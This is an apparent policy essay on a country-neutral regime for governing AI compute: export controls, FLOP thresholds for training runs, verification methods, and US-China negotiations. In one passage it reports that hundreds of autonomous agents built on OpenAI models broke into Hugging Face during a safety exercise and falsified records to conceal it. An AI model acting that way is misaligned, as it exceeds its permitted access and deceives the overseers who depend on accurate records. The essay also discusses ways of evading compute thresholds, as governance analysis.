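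Like any export control, this design would also leave the exporting country's own developers unrestricted unless that country applied the same conditions to domestic sales.

### The same duties for every large training run

A rule for training runs would bind suppliers as well as buyers. Every participating state would require its developers to register runs above a set number of FLOP, test the resulting models and report serious incidents. The rule might also require developers to get permission before training starts. National regulators would apply the common rules, and an international body would check on the regulators.

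The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal, but the company providing it must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether it is French, American or Chinese.

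The United States briefly had a related rule for its own companies. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had networks above a set speed. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order showed such reporting was administratively possible. But both the EU and American systems relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

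Researchers disagree about where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them above 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would put the ban at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence from 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27. The most permissive bans allow a thousand times as much compute as the strictest, which suggests that nobody can reliably say how much compute is dangerous.

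Wasil and colleagues' strongest lesson is that an agreement of this kind needs inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. The programme was exposed only after participants defected in 1989 and 1992. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can both send inspectors.

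These two bodies also give powerful states extra influence but no individual veto. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The OPCW's council needs a two-thirds majority for most decisions and three-quarters to stop a surprise inspection. An AI body could similarly guarantee seats to the United States and China but let a large majority order an inspection.

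Inspections do not guarantee punishment, because the IAEA and the OPCW depend on the UN Security Council for serious enforcement. Russia used its veto there to protect Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. Wasil and colleagues also recommend offering members benefits, as the IAEA does by supporting civilian nuclear energy.

Common duties would still not cover smaller training runs, states that did not join, or the later use of a finished model. Governments would also have to decide whether the rules applied to military laboratories. If governments exempted these laboratories, a state could move its most sensitive training there.

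### One order from three buyers

The following example is an illustration, not a real order. Suppose an American, an Emirati and a Chinese company each want to buy 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre in their own country. Each plans to train the same kind of model for 90 days. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, so at 40% utilisation each H100 achieves 40% of its theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second. The training run would use:

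100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

It would pass the EU's threshold in just under three days. The designs would treat the three companies as follows:

| Buyer | Shared chip list | Published conditions | Common training duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | No export licence needed | No export licence needed | Must register the run and follow the common rules |
| Emirati | US officials decide | Licence if it meets the conditions | Same duties as the American company |
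| Chinese | US officials decide and could refuse because of the country | Licence if it meets the same conditions | Same duties, but no right to buy the chips |

With a shared list, whether the Emirati and Chinese companies could buy American chips would depend on American policy at the time. If the United States refused, another member could sell them similar chips and notify the other members, but that would be difficult for now because American companies dominate the market.

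Published conditions would treat the Emirati and Chinese companies alike, but the American one differently. It is easier to be neutral among foreign buyers than between foreign and domestic ones. In January 2026, for example, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the country, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The tariff applies regardless of the foreign customer's nationality, but not to chips for American customers at home.

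Common rules on training would apply equally to all three companies. If governments adopted Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit, none of the companies could carry out the run. Under *A Narrow Path*, the run would be small enough to license, but the data centre would be too fast, because the plan also bans computing speeds above 10^19 operations a second, which is about the speed of 10,000 H100s.

But a rule about training does not oblige anyone to sell chips. Washington could still block sales to China even if China accepted the same duties as the United States. Combining the two designs would solve this, because a company that accepted the training duties and passed inspections would qualify for a chip licence. Access to chips would then be the benefit that Wasil and colleagues recommend offering to members.

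Besides limiting the number of chips, such a licence would require somebody to check how the buyer used them, because a smaller cluster can do the same training in more time.

### What inspectors would have to check

A shared list needs little verification beyond ordinary customs work. The other designs require governments to know where the chips are and who controls them, and common training duties also require them to measure training runs. Ansari rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The main ones are:

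| What to verify | Usable now | Needs more engineering | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Inspections, analysis of trade data | Location checks by software, chip registries | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Ownership and users | Cloud providers' billing records | Identity checks coordinated between providers | |
| Size of training runs | Electricity records, software that recognises training in cooperative data centres | Recognising training that someone is trying to disguise | Meters on chips, cryptographic proof of training |

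Software can check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and notes that the H100 already has security features that could support these checks.

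A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A registry could track each chip from the factory through every sale, and cloud companies could check their customers' identities. Under the November 2026 US rule, exporters are already expected to keep records of these checks, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A neutral rule could use the same records to identify who was responsible for a training run, without making a Chinese parent company a reason for refusal. The main weakness is that a customer can split its work between providers that do not share information.

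Measuring the run itself is harder. Software has recognised AI training in cooperative data centres with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. A meter on each chip could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

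For proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector would repeat selected parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted, to check that one copy led to the next. This could reveal a false declaration without repeating the whole run, but researchers have not yet developed a secure and efficient version.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about monitoring known data centres. They argue that governments could gather chips in facilities monitored by permanent inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and switch off any facility they could not verify. This would probably work technically, but it would be expensive and intrusive. The paper leaves out legal and sovereignty problems and does not explain how the United States and China would check each other. Ansari's list of unfinished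 technology matters most if governments want to check training without giving foreign inspectors that much access.

Both approaches depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. The 100,000-chip data centre in the example would be hard to hide. But 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and 1,000 could do so in less than ten months. A rule with the EU's threshold could therefore miss a developer who trains a model slowly in a fairly ordinary-looking building.

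The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Sales records help too. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for.

### Does compute still track risk as algorithms improve?

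All these designs assume that more compute makes a model more dangerous. Better algorithms weaken that connection by letting developers achieve the same results with fewer operations. The researcher Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari cites, argues that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail for this reason.

Developers can also avoid a threshold without any new discovery. They can improve an existing model with extra training that often takes less than 1% of the original compute. They can run a finished model for longer on each answer. Or they can train a large "teacher" model, keep it private and use it to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. A duty to register every large training run would cover the teacher even if the company never released it, but would not cover a small model trained on the answers of another company's large one.

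Splitting up the work is another option. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. The leading models are much larger, and it is unclear whether the method will work for them. If it does, large data centres will be less reliable evidence of large training runs.

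Defenders of compute limits reply that regulators can revise them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad range of tasks and lowering the threshold when a new model matches earlier results with less compute. If a model needed only a quarter of the compute for the same score, regulators might divide the threshold by four. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold but includes no formula for doing so.

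There is also a case for raising the EU threshold. Compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit covers more models each year. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. A higher threshold would help regulators concentrate on the few most advanced models, but a lower one would be better for stopping a particular dangerous capability from spreading, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

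Lowering the threshold, however, would bring more developers under the rule, including universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have to find much smaller data centres. Chips would present the same difficulty as computers did in the 1990s, when ordinary machines improved so much that the old limits became impossible to enforce.

Compute thresholds are better defended as a way for regulators to choose which models to examine, and when. Officials can estimate the size of a run before it starts, but they can only test a model's abilities once at least part of the training is done. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A threshold could therefore trigger security measures and tests, and the test results would determine what happens next.

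This defence works for dangers that appear first in the largest models. It does not help with a small model that is already dangerous, and Ansari cites research suggesting that models well below current thresholds can pose serious safety risks. It also would not stop others from reproducing a large model's abilities with less compute a few years later. Compute limits could delay that spread and give governments time to prepare, but the length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve.

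## Whether the United States, China and other states would accept such a rule

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, so a common rule on AI compute would need the consent of the United States and China. In November 2026 neither government was offering to bind its own AI developers to such a rule. They had begun to discuss AI accidents and the testing of new models, but were also quarrelling over chips in the week their presidents met.

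### What Beijing and Washington have said

China complains that American chip controls are discriminatory. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies around the world about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's. China's Commerce Ministry called the restrictions on Chinese companies discriminatory, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports that the US then softened its wording, but the ministry said the guidance was as discriminatory as before.

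A country-neutral rule would resolve this complaint, but Beijing has others. The ministry also said the American guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that in November 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and interfering in China's trade with third countries. China could make similar objections to a neutral rule if it set a low limit on training runs or required Chinese data centres to admit foreign inspectors.

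China's formal proposals seem more favourable to a non-discriminatory, risk-based rule, but they do not include foreign inspections or limits on compute, which would require concessions from China. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, said that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

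China's own export controls are not country-neutral. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that China has also told South Korean companies not to sell equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. That demand is hard to distinguish from the "long-arm jurisdiction" that Beijing condemns. But China may be using targeted controls mainly to retaliate, and it could still prefer that every country gave them up.

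American officials talk mostly about staying ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US AI companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in November, he said they both wanted AI regulations, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Trump's two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own regulations.

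Most of the pressure in Congress is for tighter controls on China. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November chip rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes", VOA reports. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, instead wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which would restrict American companies too.

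### The AI dialogue agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. The White House text left out which agencies would run the channel and which incidents would require its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

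Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the two governments also expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. The United States announced its new chip rule on 16 November, before the first formal session had taken place. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, saying the rule went against understandings between the two leaders.

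Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The understanding is country-neutral because it applies equally to both armed forces. It also requires no inspections and doesn't make either side give up chips, which probably made it easier to reach.

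The planned AI incident channel between the United States and China could show whether the two governments can write a common rule with some practical effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. If they did, the same event would create the same duty in both countries, and a common duty to report large training runs would look more realistic.

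Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is doubtful. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship between the United States and China allows. He also thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder.

### Can a neutral regime survive rivalry?

Wassenaar's founders negotiated during a break in great-power rivalry. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, describes the regime as part of a wider American effort to bring the former Soviet bloc into a cooperative international order. He points out that Russia is no longer willing to try to cooperate and that China now produces too much to be left out.

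Christopher Ford, formerly the senior State Department official for non-proliferation, argues in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that Wassenaar's designers assumed the major states would deny advanced weapons technology to a few small "rogue" states and trade fairly freely with one another. Western governments also hoped that membership would draw former Communist countries towards liberal democracy.

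If the major states are preparing for conflict with each other, a regime built on those assumptions may fail to restrain the most dangerous buyers, and trade between members could even help a rival arm. Ford therefore wants more controls based on the destination and fewer based only on the item, the reverse of the change from CoCom to Wassenaar.

Ford's own article provides the best counterexample. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, after India's nuclear test showed that a country could turn civilian nuclear technology to military use. The Soviet Union took part despite the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had also drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

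Ford argues that each superpower would have been worse off if more countries had acquired the bomb. Its own arsenal would have counted for less, and small states could have threatened much stronger ones. More conflicts could also have turned nuclear by accident or miscalculation.

For nearly twenty years, the United States and several of its allies belonged to both CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They cooperated with Moscow on nuclear exports while restricting its access to computers. Rivals can therefore agree on rules for supplying dangerous technology without first settling their differences.

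The nuclear rules were meant to keep the technology from other countries. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs while the other members give up the right to acquire them. The nuclear precedent therefore supports an American-Chinese agreement to withhold dangerous AI from others much more than it supports a rule that gives American and Chinese companies equal access to chips.

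A comparable agreement on AI would require both governments to take a danger from third parties seriously. Bessent has said that talks before the September summit covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. In at least one serious incident so far, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified records to try to hide it, VOA reports. A similar failure could disrupt a hospital or a power grid in either country.

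Uncontrolled agents are only partly comparable to a new nuclear state. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an American company's models, so keeping chips from third countries would not have prevented the attack. The risk of such accidents is a reason for leading developers, including American and Chinese ones, to have common duties. Terrorism is closer to the nuclear case, because the American and Chinese governments could both benefit from keeping certain chips and models away from terrorists.

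It is less clear whether either fear outweighs the two governments' fear of each other. India's nuclear test made the danger of proliferation hard to deny, and a major AI attack by a terrorist or criminal group might do the same for AI. Without such an attack, a joint American-Chinese list of chips or models to withhold from these groups would be useful evidence that the two governments fear them more than each other.

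### Would a rival obstruct the rules from inside?

Russia's use of its veto in Wassenaar, which operates by consensus, is a reason not to give China a similar one. According to Lind and Mastanduno, critics also accuse Russia of using members' shared information for intelligence purposes. In an AI regime, China could block controls on chips it wanted to buy, and its officials might use other countries' reports to learn where to look for them.

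Shared interests have not prevented deadlock in the Nuclear Suppliers Group either. Ford describes it as stalemated, particularly over whether to admit India. Its members have also failed to agree to supply only countries that accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The United States and Japan require their customers to accept it, but China, Russia and South Korea do not, so a buyer that dislikes inspections has a reason to choose one of those three. A similar gap in an AI regime could let chipmakers compete by vetting buyers less strictly.

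Ford also describes China's record with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. He writes that China repeatedly promised to follow the group's standards without being a member, and repeatedly broke its promises. At least twice, the United States relaxed sanctions in return for a promise. Ford is a former American official, but his account is a reason to make access to chips depend on inspection rather than on a promise alone.

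There is a good case for including China anyway. A state outside a regime doesn't have to report its sales or accept inspections, and it can sell to buyers that members have refused. A regime without China might work while American companies dominate the market, but it would have little control if Chinese chips improved enough for buyers to choose Huawei instead. Russia's vetoes in Wassenaar have also done less damage than they might have, because other members adopted parallel controls.

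The decision rule would determine how much harm an obstructive member could do. If every update to a chip list needs consensus, one member can make the list obsolete by withholding agreement. Members could instead agree at the start on a formula that moves a threshold automatically as algorithms improve, unless a large majority votes to stop it. Rules about conduct would also need fewer updates than a chip list. Ford notes that the laws of war have lasted through changes in weapons because these laws regulate behaviour and effects.

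However, China and the United States might both refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Other governments should judge both countries more by their behaviour in a small scheme, such as the incident channel, than by predictions about their character. If China reports an accident that embarrasses a Chinese company, for example, other governments will have some reason to expect it to follow a larger set of rules.

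### China's need for foreign chips

China still depends heavily on foreign computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If the forecast is right, strict enforcement would threaten about two-fifths of China's advanced compute.

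This dependence gives China a reason to accept common rules in return for reliable access. Chinese companies' access now depends on US policy, which has changed repeatedly since 2022. A licence that officials could refuse only if the applicant had broken published conditions would be more valuable to these companies than one that depended on relations between Trump and Xi.

But Beijing could decide to wait. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is trying to develop its own, although he thinks it is "probably many years behind". The November rule may speed up this effort. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the day after the announcement, while shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6%. If Beijing expected China to make enough good chips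 within five years, it would have little reason to accept permanent inspections to relieve a temporary shortage.

Lind and Mastanduno think waiting is likely to favour China. They draw three lessons from CoCom: controls tend to expand, goods get around them while the target adapts, and disputes over enforcement divide the countries imposing the controls. They see all three problems in the current controls.

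President Biden's national security adviser promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies with a "high fence" around it, but the controls kept expanding. In December 2024, for example, the United States added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the yard small was a daily struggle against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies. Wider controls are harder to enforce, and they give allies more reasons to object.

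Controlled goods have also continued to reach China. The study cites reports that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into the country during the second Trump administration, and that more than a dozen organisations linked to the Chinese state bought restricted chips. Chinese companies adapted as well. SMIC could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, so it used older ones to make better chips than American officials had expected, though a smaller share of its chips were usable than at its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

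Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips is a small part of the market, and Megaspeed alone bought several times as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. Lind and Mastanduno treat this as a sign that controls may encourage innovation, but DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips. Its success shows that Chinese developers can do a lot with limited hardware, but not whether they could manage without foreign hardware.

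The comparison with the Soviet Union is more persuasive. China has advantages that Moscow lacked:

| | Soviet Union under CoCom | China under current controls |
|---|---|---|
| Use of foreign technology | Factories struggled to copy and spread it | Companies absorb it quickly and improve on it |
| Importance as a trading partner | The Soviet bloc had at most 10% of CoCom members' trade | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
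| Threat to America's allies | An immediate danger to most of them | Serious for Japan; less direct for Germany and the Netherlands |
| Means of retaliation | Few, apart from energy supplies | Critical minerals, access to a huge market, pressure on foreign companies |
| Coordination against it | One organisation, whose decisions applied to all members at once | Separate deals, announced at different times |

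The last difference has already helped China. After the United States announced controls on chipmaking equipment, Chinese companies had time to stockpile machines before other governments introduced their own restrictions.

China is therefore in a stronger position to hold out than the Soviet Union was, though it may not be able to supply itself soon. The small number of H200 orders is ambiguous evidence, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. They now need a licensed supplier to rent large amounts of compute, so their future orders will be better evidence. A sharp rise in H200 orders would suggest that they still need foreign chips. If orders stay low and Chinese companies keep releasing competitive models trained on Chinese hardware, Beijing will have less reason to bargain.

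An American offer of access may lose value over time. Washington has the most to offer while China is far behind, but American officials also see the least need to compromise then.

### Would Washington share its lead?

There is a strong argument against selling chips to China under such a rule. The United States could not take the chips back if China later broke the rule, and the technology for checking how a distant data centre uses its chips is unfinished.

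China's policy of military-civil fusion adds to the problem. According to Ford, the policy is meant to remove the boundary between the civilian economy and the armed forces so that each can use the other's technology. Even if a Chinese company sincerely promised to use its chips only for civilian work, the army could still benefit from what the company learned. Ford concludes that the United States should treat all of China as the end user. On this view, a rule based on each company's conduct would miss the main danger.

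This is the best argument for keeping controls that target China. But the same concern could apply to any country where AI companies work closely with the armed forces, including the United States. The concern is a better reason for Americans to be suspicious of Chinese buyers than for asking China to accept rules that American companies do not have to follow.

The case for a compromise is that the lead may be worth less, and may end sooner, than its defenders think. Lewis argues that China can already make chips about a decade behind the best ones, and that these are good enough for modern weapons. In his view, corruption has held back China's armed forces more than a shortage of chips has. He may be right about missiles and aircraft, but his argument is less convincing for large AI models, which need huge amounts of computing power and are the main subject of the November rule.

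Washington has also shown that it will sometimes trade part of its lead for Chinese concessions. By August 2025 the Trump administration had again let Nvidia sell China its H20 chip and had relaxed controls on chip-design software, reportedly because China had eased its restrictions on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno criticise this kind of bargaining because it undermines the claim that the controls protect national security. But in principle, China could accept inspections in a similar deal.

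That arrangement was already under strain before November. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Beijing now says the November rule broke an agreement. The broader trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A compute agreement would have to last much longer to be useful, and neither government has much reason to trust the other to keep it.

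It might be safer for the United States to offer rented computing power than chips. The operator of an American-owned data centre could cut off a Chinese customer that broke the conditions, and could observe more of the customer's activity than if the chips were in Shanghai. The November rule allows licences for this but does not guarantee one to a company that meets set conditions. China might still prefer chips it could keep, because it objects to the United States being able to cut off access.

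The United States and China also want different parts of a country-neutral regime. Common duties on large training runs would preserve the US lead in hardware, but China would have to accept inspections and would get little in return. China would gain much more from guaranteed access to chips, but the United States would then have to give up its most effective control.

A serious American offer would have to give China something and restrict American companies in some way. Washington could, for instance, invite foreign inspectors into an American data centre in exchange for equivalent access in China, or publish conditions under which a Chinese company would be entitled to a licence. It had announced neither by late November 2026.

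### Allies and the countries in between

A rule supported only by the United States and China would leave out many of the countries that make chipmaking equipment or host large data centres. Their governments have good reasons to prefer neutral rules. A Dutch toolmaker loses sales when its government restricts exports to China, and Japanese and German companies risk Chinese retaliation. European governments have resisted naming a target country, and Japan has carefully avoided mentioning China in its controls. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands restricted its exports only "under significant duress".

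Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two export control specialists, have proposed "CoCom's daughter", a new regime of "techno-democracies" directed at China, Russia and other authoritarian states. It could give its members common rules and better enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno oppose it because it would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China. They think some allies, such as South Korea, might refuse to join, and that Washington would then threaten those countries' companies with sanctions.

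A country-neutral regime would avoid this choice, but close allies would also lose the easier access to American technology that they now have. A German data centre would have to provide the same records and accept the same inspections as one in Brazil. Germany might accept this in exchange for better relations with China, but its companies would notice the extra work before the benefit.

Lewis writes that European governments' main security problem is Russia, and that American criticism of NATO has made them suspicious of Washington's requests for help with China. He thinks they might still control some exports to China because they fear Chinese competition could destroy European industries. This would be a weak basis for a neutral rule, because controls meant to protect European industry from China would also target China.

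Neutral conditions would probably be an improvement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The November rule exempts American cloud companies from its licence requirement in these countries. If those companies had to meet the same security conditions as local companies, the local ones could compete on more equal terms. But a neutral rule would still require data centres to check their customers, and those that profited from renting to Chinese companies might lose business.

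Companies in these countries may also face conflicting demands. SHINE reports that during the 2025 dispute over Huawei's chips, China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped implement the American measures could be breaking Chinese law. If Beijing took the same position on the November rule, a Malaysian data centre could face American penalties for renting chips to a Chinese customer and Chinese penalties for refusing. A rule that both powers recognised would remove this problem, which neither Malaysia nor its companies can solve alone.

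However, the countries with the most to gain from such a rule may not work together to get it. Each can ask Washington for its own exemption, and a government that gets one has less reason to demand general rules. The United States already makes exceptions for preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates, and Trump is seeking closer cooperation on AI with India, Australia and Japan. The five countries could put pressure on the United States and China by proposing common conditions for access, but if they negotiate separately, the most likely result is another American list that gives countries different levels of access.
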